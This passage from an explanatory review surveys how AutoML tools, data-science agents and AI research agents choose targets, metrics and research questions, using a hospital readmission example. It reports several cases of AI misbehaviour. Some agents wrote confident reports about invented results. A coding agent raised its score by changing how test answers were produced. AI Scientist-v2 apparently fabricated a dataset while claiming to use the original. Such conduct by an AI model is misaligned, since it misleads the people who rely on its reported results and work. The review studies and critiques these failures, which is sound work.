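The short list also needs some variety. Otherwise, the top five tasks might all predict unplanned readmissions over slightly different periods, and the doctor would never see the option of predicting emergency visits.

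Karmaker and colleagues proposed judging a task's promise by whether it is valid, whether it has enough past cases, whether the user likes that kind of task, and how much it is worth to the business. Past cases are easy to count, but they said the best way to assess business value might be to ask experienced people. They called the definition of promise a philosophical question with no single right answer, and in their flight example they picked the recommended tasks by hand.

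They also suggested that a new user start with preferences learned in a similar field instead of from nothing. In their example, a truck rental company uses a ranking learned from car rentals. This could save a hospital time, but it could also give the hospital someone else's priorities. A ranking learned from American hospitals might put 30-day readmissions first for Fraser Health, even though US Medicare's penalties for them don't apply in Canada.

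Translating tasks into plain language has a drawback too, because a weak task can sound sensible when it comes with a reason. The example on the PyPI page for Trane, a free package, generates 168 tasks from a table of locations, dates and ratings. A version of Trane's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives a reason for each proposed task. One task is to predict the first rating for each location, on the grounds that this can provide insights into guests' average satisfaction, but a single guest's rating is weak evidence of the average.

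Few researchers worked on task formulation at first. Of the AutoML reviews that Vazquez examined, 18 covered model selection and only two, by Karmaker and colleagues and by De Bie and colleagues, covered task formulation. Vazquez counted reviews, not individual tools, so the figures show what reviewers thought AutoML included. The search for reviews took place in May 2022, before the spread of chatbots.

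### What language models change

Language models make the early steps of this design much easier. Pernican could only match a column name to a group of words. A language model can usually recognise that a date of birth won't change and that a flight can't arrive before it leaves. It can also turn a doctor's sentence into a labelling function, much as GPT-4 turned short task descriptions into rewards for robots. An assistant built on such a model could ask the doctor whether planned stays should count and how soon after discharge the nurses can call.

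Ranking remains difficult because a short request leaves so much out. If a manager asks for help with readmissions, a language model may well propose predicting unplanned readmission within 30 days because that definition is common. If it can search the medical literature, it might find Du and colleagues' trial and suggest emergency visits instead, which would be better advice than many hospitals get. Someone would still have to tell it whether the manager cares more about Medicare's penalty or about patients having a safe first week at home.

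The robot experiments in the previous section give a rough idea of how much a slightly wrong objective can worsen results. The four-legged robot ran more slowly with a measure of success devised by a language model than with the researchers' own, even though the written task explicitly asked for speed. A request to "help patients stay well at home" is far more open to interpretation than a request for speed.

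Agreement with experts would be weak evidence that a language model chooses good targets. The developers of the health software presumably had experts too, and they chose cost as the target. A model trained on what experts have written might make the same choice for the same reasons.

A better test would build one call list from the experts' target and another from the language model's, randomly assign patients to one list or the other, and see which group did better. The hospital would first have to decide what counts as doing better. It would also need a lot of patients, because many of the sickest would be called under either target, and only the remaining patients could differ in whether they were called. Du and colleagues' trial included thousands of people, even though it only compared calling patients with not calling them.

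## Data-science agents that make all these choices in one run

So far the hospital has chosen its target, features, metric and threshold one at a time, usually with a different tool for each. Its manager could instead give a data-science agent the discharge records and ask it to "build a model that helps the nurses decide whom to call." The agent would then make the remaining choices itself.

Barbon Junior, Jarrar and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Are Large Language Models the New Interface for Data Pipelines?* that a language model could read a task description and recommend suitable algorithms. Newer agents write the whole program, and they can fill in whatever the request leaves out without the user noticing. A conventional AutoML tool doesn't start until someone has named the column to predict, so the user at least knows there was a choice.

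Most agents work in a loop:

1. **Read the task.** The language model picks out the target, the kind of prediction and the metric, or supplies them if the request doesn't.
2. **Inspect the data.** It looks at the column names, the number of rows and perhaps a few sample records.
3. **Draft code.** It writes a script that cleans the data, builds features, trains a model and prints a score.
4. **Run it.** If the script crashes, the error message goes back to the language model, which repairs the code.
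5. **Read the score.**
6. **Revise.** It changes the script and runs it again until the time or the number of attempts runs out. The user gets the best version.

*DoctorAgents* (2026), a system for small clinical datasets that follow patients over time, starts from the user's description of the data and assigns drafting, repairing, evaluating and revising to separate agents. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Machine Learning with Evidence-based Planning* (2026) describes a similar system for medical images, which searches the literature for better settings when a score is poor. It also divides the images into training, validation and test sets if the user hasn't. A patient may have several scans, so if the code divides the data by scan, the same patient can end up in both the training and the test data, and the model will look better than it is.

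### AIDE's search through programs

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat the whole job as one search:

$$s^* = \underset{s \in \mathcal{S}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; h(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible programs, $h(s)$ is the score of program $s$, such as its accuracy on validation data, and $s^*$ is the program with the highest score. Auto-WEKA's formula has much the same form, but Auto-WEKA could only choose from a list of algorithms and settings, while AIDE can try any Python script a language model can write.

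AIDE keeps every script in a tree, where each branch is an attempt to fix or improve the script it grew from. It chooses each step by a simple fixed rule. It first drafts a set number of different scripts from scratch. After that, it debugs a broken script if one is worth repairing, and otherwise improves the best script so far. Each improvement makes a single change, so that its effect on the score is easy to see. The language model gets a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores, because the full history would soon become too long.

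With invented scores, a run on the hospital's records might begin like this:

| Attempt | Starts from | Change | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Draft a logistic regression | 0.52 |
| 2 | Nothing | Draft a random forest | 0.58 |
| 3 | Nothing | Draft a boosted-tree model | Crashes |
| 4 | Attempt 3 | Convert ward names to numbers | 0.57 |
| 5 | Attempt 2 | Add admissions in the past year | 0.60 |
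| 6 | Attempt 5 | Leave out planned returns | 0.41 |
| 7 | Attempt 5 | Average the forest with boosted trees | 0.61 |

Attempt 6 would give the nurses a more useful list. But leaving out planned returns lowers the score, as it did in the Taiwanese study, so AIDE goes back to attempt 5. A person watching the run might stop there and ask which patients the hospital wants to find, but the search's only criterion is $h$.

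The formula also assumes that $h$ scores every script in the same way. But AIDE's own code splits the records into training and validation data, so two scripts may be tested on different patients, and part of the gap between their scores may come from the split. AIDE's published results don't have this weakness because people chose the test data.

Jiang and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo on 16 Kaggle competitions that used tabular data. On average, it beat 51% of the human entrants, while H2O, the AutoML tool, beat 35% and a person working with ChatGPT beat 41%. AIDE's results ranged from beating 13% of entrants in one competition to 92% in another. H2O had only ten minutes per competition, so it might have done better with more time.

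### Planning with several agents

*AutoML-Agent* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) divides the work among several agents. A manager agent checks the request, and a second agent turns it into a structured list of requirements. The manager then retrieves relevant knowledge and writes several plans. Data and model agents simulate each plan by having the language model estimate what would happen, without training anything. The manager picks the best plan, and another agent writes and debugs the code for it.

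AIDE has to run a program to evaluate it, while AutoML-Agent rejects most plans before any code is written. This saves time, and Trirat and colleagues report that AutoML-Agent was eight times faster than SELA, which trains models as it searches, with similar or better results. The risk is that a language model may approve a plan that works badly on the hospital's data.

The manager agent asks the user for clarification if the request isn't valid. A request to help nurses decide which patients to call would probably pass, since software can build a model from it. The next agent might then write "target: readmission within 30 days; metric: F1" in a file that the user may never open. Most of the problem formulation would then be done without the user having answered any questions.

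The tests of AutoML-Agent couldn't show whether such a guess was any good, because the metrics were preset. The *AutoML-Agent* project page lists one for each of the 14 datasets, which covered seven kinds of task. Clustering usually means finding groups that nobody has defined in advance, but even it had a preset metric, the Rand index, which measures how closely the groups match known classes.

### What a Kaggle medal measures

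OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in 2024, is a widely used test of these agents. It gives them past Kaggle competitions and compares their entries with those of the human competitors. The main measure is the share of competitions in which an agent would have won a bronze, silver or gold medal. Jiang and colleagues reprint the first scores, in percentages of all the competitions:

| Agent | Language model | Valid entry | Above the median competitor | Any medal |
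|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8 | 29.4 | 16.9 |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

AIDE won about ten times as many medals as MLAB with the same language model, so the search method mattered a lot. The language model did too, since o1-preview nearly doubled AIDE's result.

These models are now old, and later agents do much better. *MLZero* (Fang et al., 2025) reports six gold medals on MLE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test. It also reports that its system still beat full-size competitors when it ran on a small language model.

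A competition medal is good evidence that an agent can build an accurate model, but little evidence that it can formulate a problem, because the organisers have already chosen the target and the metric. Suppose a hospital ran a competition to predict every readmission within 30 days, including planned returns for chemotherapy. An agent could win gold by skilfully predicting the chemotherapy appointments. Predicting emergency visits instead might help the hospital more, but that entry would score badly because it predicts a different target from the one the organisers chose.

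### Three levels of automation, and a system that runs on live users

*AgentX* (2026), a report on a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, divides this kind of software into three levels. In pipeline automation, a language model carries out steps in a familiar procedure, as CAAFE does when it proposes features. In experimental automation, an agent such as AIDE rewrites whole programs and uses the results to decide what to try next. In research automation, the agent also formulates the problem and the hypotheses.

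The line between the lower two levels is unclear. The report's introduction cites AutoML-Agent as an example of experimental automation, but its review of earlier work lists it under pipeline automation. The difference hardly matters for problem formulation because people supply the objective at both levels, and an agent can take over nearly all the engineering without reaching the third level.

Kuaishou's system improves the software that recommends videos to users. One agent proposes changes, a second writes the code, and a third tests each change on some of the app's users and recommends keeping it, dropping it or testing it for longer. A fourth part of the system revises the agents' instructions using records of earlier runs.

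People set the objective, choose which part of the business the agents can change, and set guardrails, which are metrics that a change mustn't damage too much. They also review the shortlisted ideas before any coding begins, and can approve, revise, defer or reject each one. Severe damage to a guardrail metric automatically blocks a change. If the damage is moderate, a person decides whether the gain is worth it.

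Within those limits the agents still make choices about what the app should promote. In one case the objective was to increase the time users spent watching, without reducing the number of videos shown. The system proposed five ideas and chose to favour videos that people shared, saved or replayed. Its first version produced gains too small to be statistically reliable. The agents suspected that the formula was also rewarding clickbait, and wrote a second version:

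$$S = B\left(1 + \beta(u)\,\max(P - \tau,\, 0)\right)$$

- $S$ is the video's new ranking score, and $B$ is its base score.
- $P$ measures how much people share, save and replay the video.
- $\tau$ is the level that $P$ must exceed before it counts.
- $\beta(u)$ is a weight that depends on how active user $u$ is.

The agents also replaced the base score, which had measured relevance, with one aimed at viewing time. The second version increased watch time by 0.071%. People had chosen watch time as the goal, but the agents decided how much sharing and replaying made a video valuable enough to promote. A manager who saw only the 0.071% increase wouldn't know that the base score no longer measured relevance.

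Over three weeks, three copies of the system produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 went live and 10 were good enough to roll out. Kuaishou reports a 0.561% increase in time spent on the app from the changes to its main feed, and more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue from another part of the business. It also compared one copy of the system with one engineer, per week:

| | One copy of the system | One engineer |
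|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Changes ready to roll out | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Increase in time spent on the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas that reached rollout | 2.7% | 5.1% |

The system's advantage is the number of ideas it tries. An engineer's ideas were about twice as likely to succeed, and the successful ones seem to have been worth more. Dividing the gain in app time by the number of rollouts gives about 0.2% for each of the engineer's changes and 0.07% for each of the system's changes to the main feed. These are the company's own figures over a short period, and the comparison could change with different engineers.

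*AgentX* attributes most of the 268 rejections to practical obstacles. In 64.7% of cases, another experiment was already using the setting that the idea needed to change, and only 1.2% of the ideas were classed as weak or risky hypotheses. But the team assigned each idea to a single category and checked for conflicts first, so a weak idea that also had a conflict counted as a conflict. Nine in ten of the ideas that went live failed to qualify for rollout, which suggests that weak ideas were more common than the 1.2% figure implies.

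In a separate study, the system combined designs from recent research papers. It completed 180 experiments on public datasets, and 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's ranking model. The company tested 22 designs on users, of which five improved the results and two were ready to roll out. An agent like AIDE, which works only with stored data, would have stopped after the experiments on public datasets.

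As an extra safeguard, Kuaishou's system requires an agent to state before an experiment how the change should improve the model and what the training records should show if it does. In one case the score rose slightly, by 0.0003, but the records showed that the new component was barely active, so the system didn't count this as a success. After a one-line correction the component worked as intended, and the gain was 0.0022.

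### The same request, analysed many times

When a request leaves room for judgement, researchers can study how agents formulate the task by giving many of them the same data and question. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) did this with trading records from the New York Stock Exchange and 150 agents based on two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

The agents had to choose their own measures. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it had fallen by 4.6%. Both could be right, because people might have traded fewer shares at higher prices. For each hypothesis, one such choice accounted for much of the disagreement between agents, and in one case for 95% of it.

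The choice of measure also depended on the model. 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, which shows whether price changes tend to follow earlier ones. Every Opus agent used variance ratios, which compare price movements over short and long periods. Someone who ran Opus ten times would get ten analyses with the same kind of measure and might take their agreement as confirmation.

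Asking other AI agents to review the work barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five highest-rated papers did reduce it, but this was because the agents copied those papers. The agents never proposed some of the choices that human researchers did.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave agents less freedom. It fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and let the agents decide how to clean the data, handle missing values, choose other variables to adjust for and fit the model. The study covered 4,946 analyses, using four language models and three datasets. One dataset came from an earlier study of whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. In that study, 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias.

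The agents disagreed too. When they tested whether people who watch more television news have political views that fit their ideology more closely, some estimates were positive and others negative, even among the analyses that passed a quality check.

The researchers also varied the wording of the request. Some versions described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and the most extreme encouraged the agent to keep trying methods until it found support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme version than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible made a modest difference. A manager who mentions that she expects the calls to work probably does little harm, but if she asks the agent for evidence that they work, it may well produce some.

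A reader can't rely on the agent's report to reveal such problems. In early runs, some agents wrote confident reports about invented results, and others repeated published findings without analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another agent audit the full record of each run, including the code. It rejected 23% of analyses when the wording was neutral and 57% when it was most extreme. Excluding the rejected analyses reduced the effect of the wording but didn't remove it. An independent auditor would have been more convincing, because the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written some of the analyses and whose work was rejected least often among the four models.

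Even an honest list of choices can be incomplete if it follows a standard form. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from agents' analyses didn't fit their fixed list of categories. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompt alongside the code and data, and showing results from a range of reasonable analyses.

Running an agent more than once on the same request is useful. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six language models on one analysis task and found that the output varied between runs with identical settings. But those models wrote their code in a single attempt, and agents that can check and correct their work may behave differently.

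More detailed instructions may reduce the variation. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason to. The results clustered around that team's estimate.

### What the request says and what the code decides

The hospital's manager supplied the records, a sentence about nurses and telephone calls, and perhaps a time limit. The table shows how an agent might have made the remaining choices.

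| Decision | What the code might do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Count every admission within 30 days | Patients with booked treatment move up the list |
| Exclusions | Drop any row with a blank field | Patients with incomplete records disappear |
| Validation split | Divide the rows at random | The score may be too high for next year's patients |
| Metric | Maximise AUROC | Nobody checks whether a predicted risk of 10% means 10% |
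| Threshold | Keep the default of 0.5 | Only patient A, of the ten in the earlier example, gets a call |

Each of these is a common default that a busy data scientist might also have chosen. The manager could have specified any of them, but only if she had known there was a decision to make. A data scientist might have asked her about planned returns when they discussed the project, whereas an agent may choose a definition and start work without asking her.

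The exclusions are the easiest to miss. In Python, the command `dropna()` deletes every row with a blank field. On the Taiwanese hospital's records, where one field was blank in 99.9% of cases, it would delete nearly everyone, and the agent would probably notice. If instead a creatinine column were blank for 5% of patients, the script would run normally, but the model would be built without the patients whose kidneys nobody had tested. The score wouldn't reflect their absence, because the same command would have removed such patients from the test data too.

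## How research agents generate and select questions

The agents in the last section started from a request, however vague. A research agent can start from less, such as the name of a field, so it has to find a question first. If the hospital's manager told one to "study care after discharge", the agent would choose the question rather than the manager. It might investigate whether a text message works as well as a call, or whether patients who live alone need a second call.

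Most research agents go through some version of these steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model writes a list of candidate ideas.
2. **Check novelty.** The system searches the literature for papers that have already covered them.
3. **Score.** It rates each idea or compares the ideas in pairs.
4. **Select.** It keeps the ideas with the best scores.
5. **Refine.** It rewrites them, sometimes after seeing experimental results.

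The main differences between systems are what a person supplies before step 1 and what the score in step 3 rewards.

### Discovery programs before language models

Software that looks for scientific ideas is much older than chatbots. BACON, one of the discovery programs of the 1970s and 1980s, searched for simple numerical laws relating two variables. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, points out that scientists wrote all the rules these programs followed.

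*FirstResearch* (Wang, 2026) describes two other early examples. In 1986 Don Swanson showed that a useful hypothesis can come from connecting papers that nobody has read together. Some papers described what fish oil does to the blood, and others described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold. Together they suggested that fish oil might help. This approach became known as literature-based discovery. The Robot Scientist Adam, described in 2009, proposed hypotheses about what yeast genes do, ran its own experiments to test them and analysed the results. But Adam was designed for yeast genetics, so it could only investigate one kind of question.

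### Ideas scored by the model that wrote them

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that writes whole machine-learning papers for about 15 dollars each. A person gives it a template, a small working program for one subfield, along with one or two example ideas, such as changing the learning rate. One template trains diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing random noise, to draw simple shapes and a dinosaur.

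The language model then proposes 50 more ideas, taking its earlier ones into account. It writes an experimental plan for each and gives the idea marks for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It also searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work. These are the results for the diffusion template:

| Language model | Ideas, including the example | Ideas it judged novel | Finished papers | Average review score |
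|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 49 | 38 | 3.82 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 16 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 42 | 31 | 3.32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 31 | 21 | 2.30 |

The review scores come from an automated reviewer built on GPT-4o. For comparison, human reviewers give papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, an average score of about 6.

The third column shows that the novelty check removed very few ideas when Claude Sonnet 3.5 ran it. It can't show which model was the most original, because each model assessed its own ideas. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that language models can overestimate how interesting, novel or feasible an idea is. In one case, the model gave an idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty, but the automated reviewer gave the finished paper 5 and recommended rejecting it. The researchers liked the idea but suspected that it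 worked for a different reason from the one given in the paper.

The template also limits which questions the system can test, and the scores don't reflect this limit. The system tests an idea by editing the program it was given, so it can't test ideas that need a different program or new data.

### Three papers chosen from about 40 ideas

The second version did away with the template. A person types a broad topic, and the system writes something closer to a grant proposal, searching the literature while it does so. It then tests the idea with a tree of programs, much as AIDE does. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, used it to write the three papers they submitted to an ICLR workshop. People took part in choosing the questions at several points:

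1. They chose a workshop on negative results and unexpected findings, and gave the system the theme from its website.
2. The system proposed about 20 ideas, all on core machine-learning topics. The researchers wanted something more applied, so they changed the prompt to ask for ideas in areas such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more.
3. They picked three ideas from the combined list, based on how well each fitted the theme and how interesting it seemed.
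4. The system ran each idea several times, and the researchers submitted the best manuscript for each.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 from the workshop's reviewers, which was enough for acceptance. The other two fell short. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, and stress that nobody edited the ideas, code or text. That fairly describes how the system wrote the papers, but people still selected the questions by choosing three ideas out of about 40. One acceptance in three submissions also doesn't give a success rate, because the researchers had already discarded the other ideas and the weaker manuscripts. They say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper.

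The choice of workshop also mattered. The successful paper tested whether an extra penalty during training would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty did not significantly improve performance, which suited a workshop looking for negative results. The researchers later found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, so the negative result is uncertain.

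### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist starts from a more specific request. A scientist types a research goal and can add preferences, limits on experimental methods and their own ideas (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). The system's default criteria include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety.

Several agents built on Gemini, Google's language model, then divide up the work. One generates hypotheses, another checks them against the literature and a third compares them in pairs through a simulated scientific debate. Others rewrite hypotheses, group similar ones and summarise what tends to win or lose. The comparisons produce an Elo rating for each hypothesis, as in chess. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the expected score of A is

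$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and after the match its rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

- $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings before the match.
- $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses.
- $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose the hospital asks why telephone calls reduce emergency visits. Hypothesis A, that nurses catch mistakes with medicines, has a rating of 1,200. Hypothesis B, that patients worry less about ordinary symptoms after speaking to a nurse, has a rating of 1,300. These ratings are invented, and $K$ is 32, a common value in chess.

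A's expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{100/400})$, or 0.36. If the judge prefers A, A's rating rises by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, to 1,220. B loses the same amount and falls to 1,280. If B had won as expected, B would have gained only about 12 points and A would have lost the same amount. After A's win, the gap is about 59 points instead of 100, and A's expected score in a rematch is 0.42.

The update uses only the judge's preference, not the actual reasons patients go to the emergency department. One hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are wrong.

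Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings across 203 research goals and found that later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. They interpret this as the system improving its ideas. Another possible explanation is that the system was learning to produce hypotheses that its own judge rates highly, since the agents that write later hypotheses get feedback from earlier matches. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, the system's hypotheses also overtook the experts' best guesses, but this comparison also relied on the system's ratings.

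Evidence from outside the tournament is more convincing. Independent experts preferred the co-scientist's hypotheses to those of other AI systems on a small set of problems, and laboratory tests supported some of its suggestions for treating leukaemia with existing drugs. In another test, researchers asked the system how certain pieces of DNA end up in different species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but hadn't published it, and the system proposed the same mechanism. This is an impressive result for generating hypotheses, but the researchers already knew that the question was worth asking and had an answer, so it doesn't show that the system could have chosen the question.

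### A certificate for each question

A good rating doesn't tell a scientist what a question assumes or what result would prove its hypothesis wrong. Wang's FirstResearch, released in July 2026, requires the language model to write this down. A person types a topic, and the system produces a Research Question Certificate for each candidate question. For the hospital, one might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
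|---|---|
| Definition | A call is one conversation with a nurse about 48 hours after discharge |
| Assumption | Mistakes with medicines cause some emergency visits |
| Mechanism | The nurse corrects the mistake before the patient becomes ill |
| Tension | Calls reduced emergency visits but had no clear effect on readmissions |
| Question | How many daily medicines must a patient take before a call reduces emergency visits? |
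| Hypothesis | Calls help patients who take eight or more, and nobody else |
| Decisive test | Assign calls at random within each group and compare the effects |
| Result that would reject it | Calls help both groups equally |
| Update after failure | Drop the assumption about medicines |

A doctor could read this in a minute and object that patients taking eight medicines are also sicker, so a difference between the groups might have nothing to do with the medicines. The doctor would find that problem much harder to spot from only a title and a novelty score.

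The software then blocks a certificate if the mechanism or the rejecting result is blank, or if the score for derivation or falsifiability is below 3 out of 5. It has the language model repair certificates that are weak in other ways, such as not mentioning a threshold, an interaction or a point where the mechanism breaks down. Finally, it ranks the certificates by average score and breaks ties by novelty.

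These rules favour questions that specify a threshold. Du and colleagues asked whether a call reduces emergency visits, which is a good question for a hospital to answer before it hires nurses. FirstResearch would probably send it back for repair because it has no threshold. Wang's own example began with the question of when an agent should learn a new skill instead of combining old ones. The system turned this into a question about the exact degree of overlap between skills at which combining them becomes worse than learning a new one. The new question is easier to test, but it assumes that such a cutoff exists.

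Wang compared FirstResearch with simplified imitations of three other systems on ten topics about language-model agents. A DeepSeek model rated FirstResearch 4.76 out of 5 on average and the best imitation 4.32. When Wang removed the certificate, FirstResearch's score fell to 0.92.

That drop is weaker evidence for the certificate than it looks, because the judge scored derivation, falsifiability and clarity of mechanism, which are exactly what the certificate makes the model write down. The imitations, which had to use the same format, all scored above 4 without Wang's method. The 0.92 therefore probably reflects missing fields more than bad questions. No human experts rated the results, and Wang describes them as preliminary.

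### Many coding agents and a narrow range of ideas

In October 2026, Sakana AI released the successor to its earlier systems. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that runs several coding agents in parallel. A person can write a research brief and have an agent turn it into a detailed task, or write the task directly. Either way, the task needs a starting program and a second program that scores each attempt. Automatic drafting works for simple tasks but may fail on larger ones. People prepared the five tasks in the main comparison by hand.

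In each round, one agent reads the results so far and writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of requirements, without running anything. A second agent carries out the plan. The system records whether the work met the requirements, but it replaces its current best program only if a working attempt scores higher, so it rewards ideas that raise the score even if they are dull.

Lange and colleagues say that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" and tend to make small changes that improve the score in the short term. In one of their experiments, for example, they asked the system to improve the training of a small language model for mathematics. The model's accuracy on new problems rose from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, but the system did this by combining techniques from recent papers. Adding agents didn't reliably widen the search, and four weren't necessarily better than two,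 possibly because they were all working on similar improvements.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found the same habit in other coding agents. The agents began with varied ideas, then narrowed to testing hyperparameters and combining models. One repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough, though it is a long-established way of changing the learning rate during training.

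The Agentic Scientist sometimes did better than this. In one experiment, a model had to find a four-digit number in a long document split into chunks. The system first tried redesigning the network and adding training objectives, with little benefit. It then had the model use the question to decide which chunk mattered, and accuracy rose from about 52% to 91%, then to 98% after two smaller changes. The system had worked out that the difficulty lay in choosing the right chunk, which is real problem formulation. However, people had supplied the original paper, its code and the measure of success, and the task was artificial.

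Agents can also raise a score without improving the training method. In two of three runs on the mathematics task, one coding agent did this by changing how the program answered test questions, for example by generating several answers and taking the most common one. None of the automatic checks caught these changes, which the researchers found by reading the programs.

They propose involving people to widen the range of ideas. For a paper accepted at the ALIFE 2026 conference, researchers chose an old and unusual way of training neural networks, selected the benchmarks and wrote the first requirements. The system then proposed and tested ways to extend the training method. By contrast, the supervisor agent in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) isn't allowed to suggest questions. Its main task is to stop agents from abandoning an approved direction too soon.

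### What would win at the hospital

The hospital could use any of these systems, but each would need a different input and would favour a different kind of idea.

| System | What the hospital might type | What the system would favour |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | The code for its readmission model and one example idea | Changes to the model that the language model considers new, interesting and feasible |
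| The AI Scientist-v2 | "Care after discharge" | Ideas that look new after a literature search, with staff choosing among them if they follow Yamada and colleagues |
| AI co-scientist | "Explain why calls reduce emergency visits but not readmissions" | The explanation that wins the most debates |
| FirstResearch | "When should nurses telephone patients?" | A testable question with a mechanism and a threshold |
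| The Agentic Scientist | A brief and a program that calculates AUPRC | Any change that raises AUPRC |

None of these scores directly measures how much patients would gain from the answer. A scientist using the co-scientist could add that as a preference, and "interesting" might partly cover it. Otherwise, a person has to include it in the goal or the scoring program before the search begins.

### When a language model judges a language model's ideas

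Most of these systems use a language model as a judge at some stage. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that debates, Elo tournaments and reviewer agents are all forms of one model grading another.

The judge's ratings may be too high. Lu and colleagues tested automated reviewers on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. The conference had rejected about 59% of them. The table shows the reviewers' error rates as counts for 100 such papers.

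| Automated reviewer | Accepted out of 41 good papers | Accepted out of 59 rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, using its own decisions | 41 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, accepting only scores of 8 or more | 16 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, accepting scores of 6 or more | 25 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted almost every paper when the decision was left to it. Raising the cutoff helped, but the model then rejected most of the good papers. Both models are from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

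"Good" here means only that the conference accepted the paper, and human reviewers often disagree. The correlation between two people's scores for the same paper was 0.14. The 2022 papers might also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Lange and colleagues note that a later version of the work, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), included papers from after the reviewer's training cutoff.

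A judge can also make the same errors as the generator. A model that proposes a cosine schedule as a creative idea will probably also rate it as creative when reviewing it. Choosing the highest-scoring idea from a long list makes this worse because it favours ideas the judge overrates, much as a hyperparameter search favours settings that happen to suit the validation data.

Developers have tried several remedies, including giving the judge access to the literature. Gottweis and colleagues found that search tools stopped their checking agent from approving hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. But a search can prove only that an idea already exists, not that it is new, because earlier researchers may have used different words for it.

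Another approach is to change **how the judge compares ideas**. Language models can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. In the co-scientist, having the model stage a debate between two hypotheses reduced this bias. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes systems with separate critics and judges. More discussion doesn't always help. When Wang added a debate before the certificate stage, the average score fell from 4.87 to 4.60, although the test covered only three topics, too few to be conclusive.

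Researchers can check one model's scores with a second model. Wang had Gemini rescore the packages that DeepSeek had judged, and the four systems ranked in the same order. This makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of DeepSeek, but both models may be biased toward the same style of writing. Lange and colleagues also recommend using reviewers from several model families. They add that none of their measures captures how novel an idea is.

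The strongest remedies use evidence that the judge didn't produce. AutoDiscovery, one of the systems compared in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scores hypotheses by Bayesian surprise, which measures how far new evidence shifts an earlier belief. If a system gave text messages a 30% chance of working as well as calls and the data raised this to 80%, the hypothesis would score well. Clever wording alone can't produce a high score, but an error in the data, such as a mislabelled column, might. Lange and colleagues suggest fixing a final test before the search starts and keeping it where the agents can't access it.

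Even a final test has to examine more than the finished paper. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues gave The AI Scientist-v2 data containing deliberate noise. The system sometimes reported 100% accuracy, which the noise made impossible. It had apparently invented a dataset, analysed it, and claimed to have used the original. A judge that read only the paper would have scored an answer to a question the system hadn't studied. Shah recommends that journals and conferences inspect the code and the record of each run.

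Laboratory tests and clinical trials avoid many of these problems, but they are slow. Testing one explanation of why telephone calls work could take a trial as large as Du and colleagues'. If an agent produced 50 explanations, a person or a model would still have to decide which one the hospital should test first.

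## Experiments in which agents chose their own research questions

In most of the systems in the last section, a person either supplied a research goal or picked the best ideas afterwards. Fujimura's agent started with only a broad area, and nobody picked among its ideas. Fujimura also reported every run instead of choosing which papers to show.

### How the agent arrived at a question

The research agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running a model called GPT-6.1 Sol. Along with the long instruction document, it received a 2,400-word procedure for finding a question:

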